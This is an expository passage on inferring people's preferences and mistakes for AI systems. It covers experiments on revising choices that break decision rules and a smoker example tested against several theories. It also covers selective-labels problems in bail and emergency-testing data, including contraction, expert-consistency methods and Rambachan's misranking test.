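In one conflict, a participant had selected the rule that removing an option she didn't want shouldn't change her choice. She chose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. When only the first two were on offer, she chose the 40 per cent chance of $6. The screen showed both choices next to the rule and explained which option she would have picked under the rule.

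Participants selected the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent. But they broke the rules they had selected 30 per cent of the time and the rules they had not selected 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A system given only the choices could not have inferred who wanted to follow the rules.

The table shows what people did about the conflicts. It leaves out the few per cent of cases in which people made some other change.

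| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unwanted option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: swapping a prize that both gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
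| Independence: mixing the same gamble into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with better odds of reaching every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict, they sided with the rule nearly four times as often as with their original choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim that all are. Their key assumption is that the revised decision is a better guide to what someone wants, because she has strictly more information when she makes it.

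The last row shows that people changed their choices to fit a deliberately silly rule in a fifth of the conflicts with it. They had selected that rule themselves, but few of them can have wanted, on reflection, to prefer C to A. So some of the revisions towards the sensible rules probably also reflect confusion or deference.

An online version with 500 participants makes this worry more serious for the independence rule. When their choices conflicted with the rule, people changed the choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 24 per cent and changed neither in 40 per cent. The figures for the opposite rule were nearly the same, at 31, 22 and 41 per cent. Because people treated the two rules so similarly, their responses are not evidence that they accept either.

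The online participants also answered ten puzzles designed to measure whether they check an intuitive answer before giving it. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 per cent against 17). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27 against 30). If people revised their choices because they had reflected carefully, one would expect the higher scorers to favour the rule more strongly than the lower scorers. A more charitable reading is that people rely on a rule when a choice is hard. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and switched them all.

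Participants left more than a third of the conflicts between their choices and the rules as they were. Tiredness may explain some of this, since they left 31 per cent of conflicts alone the first time a rule came up and 40 per cent the last time. That difference could be due to chance, but in a version where refusing a rule cost $1, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Whether people call a choice a mistake therefore depends partly on how many times they have already been asked.

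### Two attempts to repeat the result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data, accounting for each person having supplied many answers. They compared each rule with its opposite and found a clear tendency to revise in favour of the standard rule for only two of the six, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The result for consistency is inconclusive because participants faced only seven conflicts with its opposite. Independence and dominance had more data but still showed no clear effect.

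They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. People who had selected the standard rule but broken it revised their choices to fit it 21 per cent of the time on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than the 78 per cent in Ohio suggested. Many participants also seemed not to have understood the rules. While 78 per cent selected the standard rule, 51 per cent selected its opposite, so at least 29 per cent selected both.

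Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people didn't return to some rules. People may reject the rule, as Allais did, or the rule may be so complicated that they can't see they have broken it, even with an explanation. A better explanation may help people who haven't understood the rule, but a system designed to help should stop explaining it to people who have rejected it.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the Ohio design favoured the rules, because sensible rules look better next to silly ones and nothing on the screen suggested why anyone might want to break them. In their Bonn experiment, they dropped the opposite rules, called the rest "choice assistants" instead of decision rules, and displayed the gambles so that people could see what they would have won with the other option. They also let everyone revise everything, whether or not there was a conflict.

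One of their problems shows why a person might knowingly break even the dominance rule.

| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles pay €30 with a probability of 20 per cent, but the first pays nothing 38 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent. By the dominance rule, everyone should take the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and learns that she could have had €30. With the second gamble, the most she can miss out on is €21. Someone who dreads regret therefore has a reason to take the second gamble, and she isn't obviously wrong.

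In Bonn, people selected the rules only 61 per cent of the time on average. They selected dominance nearly as often as people in Ohio did (83 per cent against 90), but branch independence fell from 82 per cent to 40. The Bonn study was run in a different country, used different wording and more exact descriptions, and left out the silly rules, so nobody can say which of these changes mattered. Whether people saw the gambles as a grid or as a list made no systematic difference to their decisions.

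The main result is the opposite of the one from Ohio. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes, although for dominance the two were about equal. These figures depend heavily on how they count people who do nothing. If someone chose not to let a rule make her decision, broke the rule and then changed nothing, they count the violation as intentional. They count it as a mistake only if she went back and changed something. But someone who changed nothing may have agreed with the rule and simply preferred to choose for herself.

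By a rough calculation from their figures, about 167 violations counted as intentional, and about 143 violations came from people who had not initially selected the rule. If all of those people did nothing, only about 24 of the 167 would be cases where someone selected a rule, broke it and then gave it up. The Ohio study had the reverse problem, because it never asked people who hadn't selected a rule whether they stood by their choices.

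### A smoker who wants to quit

Gambles for a few dollars are an easy test. A harder case is a man who says he wants to quit smoking but buys a packet every other day. Unlike Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, this man has identified his own mistake. If a researcher showed him his stated aim and his receipts, he would probably agree that they conflict and change neither, like the people behind the 37 per cent in the Ohio experiment. That experiment's method would then not settle whether his purchases were mistakes.

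*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If a smoker always takes the cheaper of two identical packets of cigarettes, the cheaper packet ranks higher, and a shopping system can safely buy it. But if he pays for a quit-smoking clinic in the morning and skips it for a cigarette at night, neither quitting nor smoking ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept that this leaves the ranking incomplete.

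Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if evidence from outside the choices shows that the person misunderstood his options. For example, an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right has not shown that he wanted to be hit. If the smoker buys "light" cigarettes because he believes they are harmless, they could discard those purchases too. In an earlier paper, they argued that addictive drugs disrupt how the brain forecasts pleasure, which would be grounds for discarding the choices he makes in the grip of a craving. That would leave his morning choices as the evidence of what he wants.

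This approach requires less than a full theory of human error, but it still needs a normative assumption to identify a mistake from a brain process. A scan can show that a craving changes how a smoker forecasts pleasure, but not that the forecast he makes without the craving is the one that should count. And a scan can't find a misunderstanding if he understands everything about the cigarette and lights it anyway.

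Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have coherent underlying preferences to uncover. They say that much of behavioural economics pictures a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults would reveal consistent preferences. Their counterexample is a customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it isn't. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may still fancy cake more when he sees it first, without making any error of reasoning.

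Savage's change of mind is open to the same doubt. He compared it to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the difference seems trifling, then realises he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. But Savage doesn't explain why the second way of looking at the price is correct. When he arranged his own gambles differently, he formed a new preference and approved of it.

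On this view, the smoker's morning resolve and his evening craving both belong to him, and clear thinking cannot determine how many evenings of relief are worth a year of life. That is plausible for the trade-off, but his factual errors are still errors, and a system can correct them without assuming that he has perfectly consistent underlying preferences.

Armstrong's proposal is to write the missing assumptions down and to take them from what people already agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often judge one another to be irrational, and that these judgements often match. The matching verdicts can supply what behaviour can't, which is how likely each planner is. In their notation, the probability of a policy π given a reward function R is

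P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over every planner p. Without P(p), the left-hand side has no value.

Suppose the smoker has one of two planners. With the first he does whatever he values most, and with the second he gives in to cravings and smokes regardless of what he values. If he values smoking more than quitting, he will smoke under either planner. If he values quitting more, he will smoke only under the second. An observer starts out thinking that he is equally likely to value smoking more or quitting more. If she gives the craving planner a probability of 0.1, then after seeing him smoke she puts the chance that he values quitting more at 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent. If she gives it 0.9, she gets 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent.

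Suppose that people who value quitting more say so 90 per cent of the time, and that people who value smoking more also claim to value quitting more 30 per cent of the time, to keep the peace. His statement then triples the odds that he values quitting more, and the two figures rise to 23 and 73 per cent. Assuming that people are fairly honest and know what they value therefore helps, but it doesn't settle which he values more without a view about cravings.

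If his friends, his doctor and the man himself all say that cravings get the better of him, the higher figure looks reasonable. But friends who dislike the smell may call his habit irrational when they only disapprove of it. Agreement may also be limited to one country. American and Indian participants differed, as mentioned earlier, so a system that learned its assumptions in one country might blame weakness of will for a habit that people in the other would explain as keeping his friends company.

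*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, and that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A system could follow such norms without working out what the smoker really wants. A grocery service might be expected to deliver the cigarettes he orders but not advertise more to him, while a health coach he signed up with might be expected to ask him an awkward question about his smoking.

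That makes the smoker much easier to deal with, and it matches how people treat each other, since a shopkeeper and a doctor behave differently towards the same person. But many roles require serving the client's interests, so a coach, for example, still needs some idea of what is good for the smoker. People also disagree about what roles require, and the record of his purchases contains nothing about what a grocer owes him.

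### Who may overrule whom

All of these proposals, except Bernheim and Rangel's on its strictest reading, could lead a system to act against a choice that someone is making now, which critics call paternalism. The usual defence comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without forbidding any of them. They say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This defence works only if people judge their own choices to be mistakes, which the revision experiments measure.

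Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a retirement adviser could improve someone's savings by enforcing the standard rules of choice under risk. By their figures, the adviser would side with the client in most of the conflicts that clients resolve, but the Bonn figures suggest that enforcing the rules would overrule a deliberate choice in about seven out of ten clear cases. The evidence is better for simple rules like transitivity than for independence, which an adviser would need most because it underlies the standard way of calculating what a risky investment is worth to someone.

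Knowledge of people's weaknesses can also be used against them. A system that can predict that the smoker will give in after two drinks could avoid mentioning cigarettes then, or it could advertise them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing someone into situations where he acts very badly by his own reward function, which would cover the advertising. But a system can't apply this definition until it has settled on what his reward function is.

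Asking permission avoids some of the trouble. The man could tell the grocery service in the morning to refuse him cigarettes for a month. If he asks it at eleven that night to lift the ban, the service has two clear instructions from the same person, and its designer must decide beforehand which one it should obey.

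## Court and hospital records in which some outcomes are never seen

The experiments with films and gambles recorded what people chose and sometimes what they thought of the choice later. Court and hospital records also show the outcomes of many decisions, which are evidence about the predictions behind those decisions. But the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, a problem called selective labels.

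### Why released defendants can't stand in for jailed ones

Statisticians often deal with missing data by reweighting. If a judge releases one in four teenagers accused of burglary, each released teenager counts as four people, himself and three who went to jail. In general, a released defendant whose file contains the facts x gets the weight

1 / P(released | x)

Under two conditions, researchers can use the outcomes of released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Defendants with the same file must be equally risky whether the judge released or jailed them, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release.

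The first condition fails if the judge used something that the file omits. In an example from the 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges can see gang tattoos, know that they predict trouble, and never release a young defendant who has one. Suppose that 40 of 100 young defendants with identical files have such a tattoo, and that half of those 40 would fail to appear in court if released, as would a tenth of the other 60. The judge releases the 60, and 6 of them fail to appear. Reweighting predicts 10 failures if all 100 are released, but the true number would be 26. A longer record would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

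The second condition can fail even if the file is complete. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that weighting can't make up for these cases, because there are no released defendants to weight. A model can still produce risk scores for them, but only by extending patterns it found in other defendants, and testing it on released defendants won't expose the errors in those scores.

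### What a second judge adds

Because some judges release more defendants than others, researchers can learn something about the defendants whom stricter judges jail. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 comparable cases.

| | Released | Failed to appear | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 600 | 60 | 400 |
| Lenient judge | 800 | 120 | 200 |

The strict judge's record alone is consistent with anywhere from none to all of her 400 detainees failing to appear if released. The lenient judge's record narrows this range. He saw 120 failures among the people he released and detained 200 others, so releasing everyone would have led to between 120 and 320 failures. Because the two caseloads are comparable, the same limits apply to hers. She saw 60 failures among the people she released, so between 60 and 260 of her detainees, or 15 to 65 per cent, would have failed to appear.

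If all the files look alike, reweighting the strict judge's releases would give an estimated failure rate of 10 per cent for the people she detained. The lenient judge's record shows that this estimate is too low. But the strict judge's record gives no information about the 200 people the lenient judge detained, whose failure rate could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

The calculation requires that cases be assigned to judges at random, and that a defendant's behaviour depend on whether he is released but not on which judge released him. A judge who frightens defendants into coming back, or who sets higher bail, would break the second requirement.

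An analyst can use the same figures to test whether an algorithm would choose better than the strict judge. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this method, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The algorithm takes the 800 defendants the lenient judge released and ranks them by predicted risk, and the analyst treats the riskiest 200 as if they had been jailed. That leaves 600 releases, as many as the strict judge made, all with known outcomes.

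If the algorithm picked its 200 people to jail at random, they would include about 30 of the 120 failures, leaving about 90. The strict judge had only 60, so she does better than chance. The algorithm matches her if its 200 include 60 failures. If they include 90, only 30 remain, which is half her number, with no more people jailed.

Contraction avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done, but it can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also favors the algorithm if that judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous people, because the 200 defendants he jailed stay in jail throughout the comparison.

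### Contraction in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict it from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. The algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tested it on 110,938 cases that weren't used in training.

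Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. It predicted that 62.6 per cent of this group would fail to appear in court, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. Judges who value freedom very highly might accept that risk. But a stricter judge who ranked defendants correctly would first jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release.

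To see whether stricter judges detain the riskiest defendants first, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. They compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, among whom cases were assigned almost at random. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second group could have drawn all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of them were in that 12 per cent.

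The extra detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. Contraction showed that the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction with a jailing rate only 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient group of judges. With a rate 6.6 points higher, it could have reduced failures to appear by 20.1 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at choosing whom to release. If they were, the people they released would be safer than people with similar files whom stricter judges released. A model trained only on the lenient judges' releases would then predict too few failures among the stricter judges' releases. Its predictions were about right, so the lenient judges' skill is an unlikely explanation for the algorithm's advantage.

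Another simulation let the algorithm rank all defendants and release the safest, including some whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that the outcomes for those people would match those of released defendants with similar files, which is the assumption that fails in the tattoo example. When the algorithm released as many defendants as the judges had, it reduced failures to appear by 24.7 per cent. It could instead keep failures at the judges' level and reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent.

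These are the study's best-known figures, and they depend most on the filled-in outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested a worst case, like the upper limit in the two-judge example, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. They estimated that the algorithm would still reduce failures by about 14 per cent or jailing by about 19 per cent. Much of the gain remains because most of it comes from jailing risky people whom judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record.

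National data on 151,461 felony defendants gave similar but smaller reductions, with either 18.8 per cent less crime (here including new arrests) or 24.5 per cent less jailing. The data didn't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction to check these results. All the simulations also assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, and none shows whether a judge who ignored it made a mistake or had other aims.

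### A copy of the judges that did better than the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This is a form of imitation learning, and it used no data on who failed to appear. They then repeated the contraction test, first jailing the defendants whom judges were most likely to jail, according to the model.

| Who chooses the extra detainees | Extra jailing needed for 9.9% fewer failures | Reduction in failures from 6.6 points more jailing |
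|---|---|---|
| Judges in the second most lenient group | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model of the judges' decisions | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Algorithm that predicts risk | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

The model trained to copy judges' decisions outperformed those judges. Separate models, each trained on a single judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, also did better than actual judges. Pooling many judges removes errors that differ between them, but that may not fully explain the first model's advantage.

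When a judge departs from what her past decisions predict, something outside the file has influenced her, perhaps her mood or the defendant's appearance. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that in New York these unrecorded influences did more harm than good on average. Economists usually assume that they are useful private information, in which case a model trained to predict the judge's decisions should do worse than she does. The New York judges were least consistent with the riskiest defendants, jailing some and treating others as if they were safe.

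The researchers call these influences noise, but some may be systematic, such as judges' reactions to defendants' faces. A copy trained only on the file can't reproduce those reactions because the file doesn't show faces, but a copy also trained on the mug shots could learn them. The file also leaves out anything useful that judges see in court, such as a mother promising to bring her son back, so a copy trained only on the file can't use it.

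The algorithm that imitated judges achieved only about half the improvement of the algorithm that predicted risk. It had much the same facts, but it weighted them as judges do, which differs from how well they predict who will fail to appear.

### Patients whom doctors did not test

Hospital records often lack an outcome because nobody ordered the test that would have revealed it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9 per cent of visits, either with a stress test or by threading an instrument into the arteries. Of the tested patients, 14.6 per cent then had a stent or bypass operation, which the researchers counted as a positive result. An algorithm used 16,405 facts about each patient, all available at the start of the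 visit, to predict who would test positive.

Unnecessary tests are easy to find because the results are on file. The researchers estimated that testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which looks worthwhile by the common American standard of $150,000. But for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the figure was over $1.3 million. Dropping every test that predictably exceeded the $150,000 standard would have eliminated 62 per cent of tests. That standard is a judgement about what a year of life is worth, and it does not come from the hospital's records.

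Missed tests are harder to find because of selective labels. Doctors tested only 38.3 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group. The algorithm's predictions implied 2,738 positive results among untested high-risk patients, ten times the number doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible and found one reason for it in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors see but research data usually omit. Where ECGs were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 per cent of patients, including every untested patient in the highest-risk group. So the doctors had useful private information, and filling in the missing results from similar tested patients would have greatly exaggerated their errors.

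Untested patients have no test results, so the researchers looked at whether they had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of either is above 2 per cent. Among untested patients in the highest-risk group, the rate was 15.6 per cent, and 3.3 per cent died. The true rate could be higher, because apart from deaths, the data covered only patients who came back to the same health system. Bail records have no equivalent second outcome, since a jailed defendant can't show his risk in another way.

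High risk alone doesn't prove that a test would have helped, because doctors may have judged some patients too frail for treatment. But many of these patients never had an ECG, a cheap and harmless procedure that doctors order even for frail patients if they suspect a heart problem.

A natural experiment provides further evidence. Staff on some shifts test more readily than others, and patients can't choose who is on duty when they fall ill. On average, more testing made no clear difference to patients' health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of about a third. This shows that more testing helped high-risk patients, though the number whom doctors wrongly left untested is very uncertain, with the researchers' estimates ranging from 15.6 to 99.5 per cent of the number tested.

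The errors also followed a pattern. A model with few factors predicted doctors' decisions best, while predicting the test results took a more complex model. Doctors gave too much weight to prominent symptoms and tested patients with chest pain especially often. A system that copied their testing decisions would therefore learn to overlook high-risk patients with less typical symptoms.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

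Random assignment leaves a range of possible answers, which researchers can narrow by making more assumptions. The table shows what different methods would conclude about the strict judge's 400 detainees if all the files looked alike. The last three rows also use the lenient judge's record.

| Method | Share of the 400 who would fail to appear | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the strict judge's releases | 10% | Jailed and released people with the same file are equally risky |
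| Compare with the lenient judge | 15% to 65% | The caseloads are comparable |
| Trust the judges where they agree | 65% | The 200 people whom even the lenient judge jails would all fail |
| Limit the hidden risk | 15% to 37.5% | Those 200 fail at most three times as often as the people he released |

Assuming that experts are right when they agree produces a single figure, but only by choosing the upper end of the range. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose this for cases that experts nearly always decide the same way. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model estimates that the chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5 per cent, they fill in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. They then reweight the remaining cases as usual. This method handles kinds of defendant whom judges never release, but not information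 that only the judge can see, such as a defendant's tattoos.

The researchers tested the method on reports of possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The method made almost no difference to accuracy on the real data, partly because there were few reports that workers were nearly certain to dismiss. The researchers also made an altered version of the data in which no dismissed report led to a removal. On that version, the method corrected a model that had given high risk scores to reports the workers rightly dismissed. This test shows that the method works when experts are right, but it doesn't measure how often they are right.

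In a later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) deal with records in which only one expert decides each case. They estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions affect a model's prediction of the next decision. If the model is confident and its prediction draws on many experts' decisions, they treat the experts as agreeing.

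De-Arteaga and colleagues also use agreement among experts as a substitute for information about goals that the recorded outcome leaves out. A call worker wants to know whether a child is at risk, and some children at risk need help without being taken from their families. A model trained only to predict removals would give those children low scores, whereas the new method identified such cases more precisely. The researchers say that the data alone can't confirm that experts are right when they agree, and a misconception shared by all the experts would be treated as knowledge.

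Another approach is to model the selection itself. The economist James Heckman's 1979 method uses one equation for who enters the data and another for the outcome, and allows the unrecorded influences on each to be related. It can give an exact answer, but that answer depends on the assumed mathematical form of the relation. A more cautious analyst might only assume a limit on how much riskier jailed people are than released people with the same file, as in the table's last row. If the limit is too low, it excludes the truth. In the tattoo example, the jailed defendants were five times as risky as the released ones, so a limit of three would have been too low.

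### Accuracy and fairness without the missing outcomes

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether an algorithm is unfair, or whether a fairer one would be just as accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study this trade-off between accuracy and fairness in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. In their main case, they judge an algorithm by its error rate for each of two groups and by the gap between the groups in how often it makes a given decision, such as release. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another.

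When outcomes are missing, nobody can locate the frontier exactly. Liu and colleagues make no assumption about why they are missing. They check whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

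If everyone in the lenient judge's caseload went free, between 12 and 32 per cent would fail to appear, depending on what his 200 detainees would have done. Even at 32 per cent, releasing them all causes fewer errors than jailing them all. An algorithm that jails this kind of defendant could therefore be improved without anyone knowing the missing outcomes. If the same range holds in both groups, and such defendants are equally common in each, releasing them also wouldn't change the gap in release rates. But if the judge had released only 400 people and 40 of them had failed to appear, the range would be 4 to 64 per cent, and neither policy would be certain to cause fewer errors.

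This comparison treats a needless detention and a missed hearing as equally bad, which is a value judgement. Liu and colleagues can also determine the frontier exactly for other ways of counting errors, but only under the two conditions that reweighting requires. They haven't yet applied their methods to real data.

In New York, the trade-off between reducing failures to appear and limiting racial disparity looked small. Under an algorithm that released as many people as the judges did, 90.1 per cent of those in jail would have been from minority groups, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. When Kleinberg and colleagues stopped the algorithm from jailing more black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it still reduced failures to appear by almost as much. Those simulations used estimated outcomes for the jailed defendants, so their accuracy depends on those defendants resembling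 the released ones.

### Collecting the missing outcomes

A court could learn more by releasing a few people whom it would normally jail. Suppose it chose 40 of the strict judge's 400 detainees at random, and 14 of them failed to appear. The estimated failure rate for all 400 would be 35 per cent, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The estimate needs no assumption about tattoos or about how judges choose, but obtaining it would result in 14 missed hearings and perhaps some new crimes. Lenders can do the same by approving a few loans they would normally refuse, and the losses are then mostly financial. A hospital could test some patients who seem healthy, although the more invasive tests carry risks.

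Randomising the advice a judge receives is easier to defend, because the judge still makes every decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and about eight facts about criminal history. In every hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signed promise.

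The trial can measure how advice changes the number of errors even though nobody sees all the errors. Suppose judges hold 1,000 hearings with advice and 1,000 without. With advice, 560 people go free on a promise and stay out of trouble, compared with 530 without it. Because hearings were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each group would have behaved well if freed. The judges must therefore have demanded bail needlessly about 30 fewer times with advice, although the total number of needless demands is unknown. Researchers can count wrongful releases directly because their outcomes are on file.

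In interim data on 1,891 real cases, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's errors. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in roughly three cases out of ten. The simulation that showed large gains for New York assumed that judges would always comply.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. No defendant's case was decided that way, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on the answer. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have far surpassed, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the risk score.

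This doesn't contradict the New York study, which compared its algorithm with judges at equal release rates. The Wisconsin score recommended cash bail more often than the judge demanded it, and a harsher rule tends to produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. Whether the judge or the algorithm is better overall depends on how bad each error is. For new criminal activity, the judge did better if a needless demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better, and the algorithm wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

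## Telling a judge's mistakes from a judge's values

A system that learned from judges' decisions would have to infer how bad judges think a needless detention is compared with a missed hearing or a new crime. But when a judge releases someone whom a risk model rates as high-risk, the reason may be her values, a misjudgment of the risk, or information the model lacks. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) works out when court records can show that a judge was mistaken.

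### A judge who predicts accurately

Rambachan describes a judge who makes no systematic errors of prediction, then checks whether a real judge's record could have come from such a person. Releasing someone who then fails to appear has a cost a for her, and jailing someone who would have come back has a cost b. If she thinks the chance of failure is p, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of a × p and jailing him has an expected cost of b × (1 − p). She therefore releases him if

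p ≤ b / (a + b)

The right-hand side is her threshold, and it expresses her values. Her threshold is 0.5 if she thinks a needless detention is as bad as a missed hearing, and 0.2 if she thinks it is a quarter as bad.

The judge's threshold may depend on some facts about the defendant. She may, for example, accept less risk when the charge is violent. She may also learn things in court that the file omits, and Rambachan puts no limit on what these might be. He requires only that her predictions be right on average for defendants with the same file. He says a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of threshold and private information, within the limits the analyst has set, could have led to her decisions.

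### Why any record can look reasonable

Suppose a judge hears 200 cases in which the defendants have the same age, race and type of charge. Half of the defendants have never missed a hearing and half have missed several. The last column comes from comparing the judge with more lenient judges, as in the previous section.

| Attendance record | Released | Released and failed to appear | Jailed | Most of the jailed who could have failed |
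|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never missed a hearing | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Missed several | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |

The judge released one group of defendants, 40 per cent of whom failed to appear in court, and jailed another group, at most 25 per cent of whom would have failed to appear. This looks like a mistake, but there are two ways to defend her.

One possibility is that she feels differently about the two kinds of defendant. Perhaps she thinks that people miss hearings because their lives are chaotic, and that jail would make this worse. She might then accept a risk of 45 per cent for them, but only 20 per cent for people who have never missed a hearing. Those two thresholds fit everything in the table.

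Without lenient judges for comparison, the analyst can't rule out the other defence. All 20 people the judge jailed despite their clean attendance records might have failed to appear if released, and she might have predicted this from something she noticed in the courtroom.

Rambachan proves that defences like these always work. If every recorded fact may affect a judge's values, each kind of file can have its own threshold, and some set of thresholds fits any pattern of decisions, provided that the jailed defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones with the same file. If the jailed defendants' missing outcomes may take any value, the judge may have had perfect foresight about everyone she jailed, and again any pattern fits. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and reward functions. Rambachan's analyst also sees some outcomes and assumes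 that the judge cares about only two kinds of error, but he still can't identify a mistake without further assumptions.

### The misranking test

An analyst has to rule out both defences. Ruling out the first requires an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a given fact affects a judge's beliefs but not what she values. In the example, the assumption would be that a defendant's attendance record matters to her only as a sign of whether he will come back. Ruling out the second requires bounds on the missing outcomes, such as those in the table's last column.

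With both in place, the judge must have used a single threshold t for all 200 defendants. Everyone she released had a risk of at most t, as she saw it. Since her predictions are right on average, the failure rate in any group she released is also at most t. By the same reasoning, the failure rate in any group she jailed is at least t. This gives

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ t ≤ lowest upper bound for any jailed group

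In the example, t would have to be at least 40 per cent and at most 25 per cent, which is impossible. Rambachan calls this a misranking. Private information can't explain it, because although it affects whom she releases, the people she releases must still be below the threshold and the people she jails above it.

The judge could also have done better by her own standards, whatever her threshold. Suppose she had released the 20 people who had never missed a hearing and instead jailed 20 of the 50 riskier people, chosen at random. The releases would have added at most 5 missed hearings and the detentions would have prevented about 8, with the same number of people in jail.

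If a judge passes the test, an analyst can infer a range for her values without measuring them directly. Suppose that the riskiest group she releases fails to appear 20 per cent of the time, and that the lowest upper bound on that rate for any group she jails is 35 per cent. Her threshold then lies between 0.20 and 0.35, so she treats a needless detention as between 0.25 and 0.54 times as bad as a missed hearing. If a judge fails the test, no threshold fits all her decisions, so an analyst has to set some aside before inferring anything from the rest.

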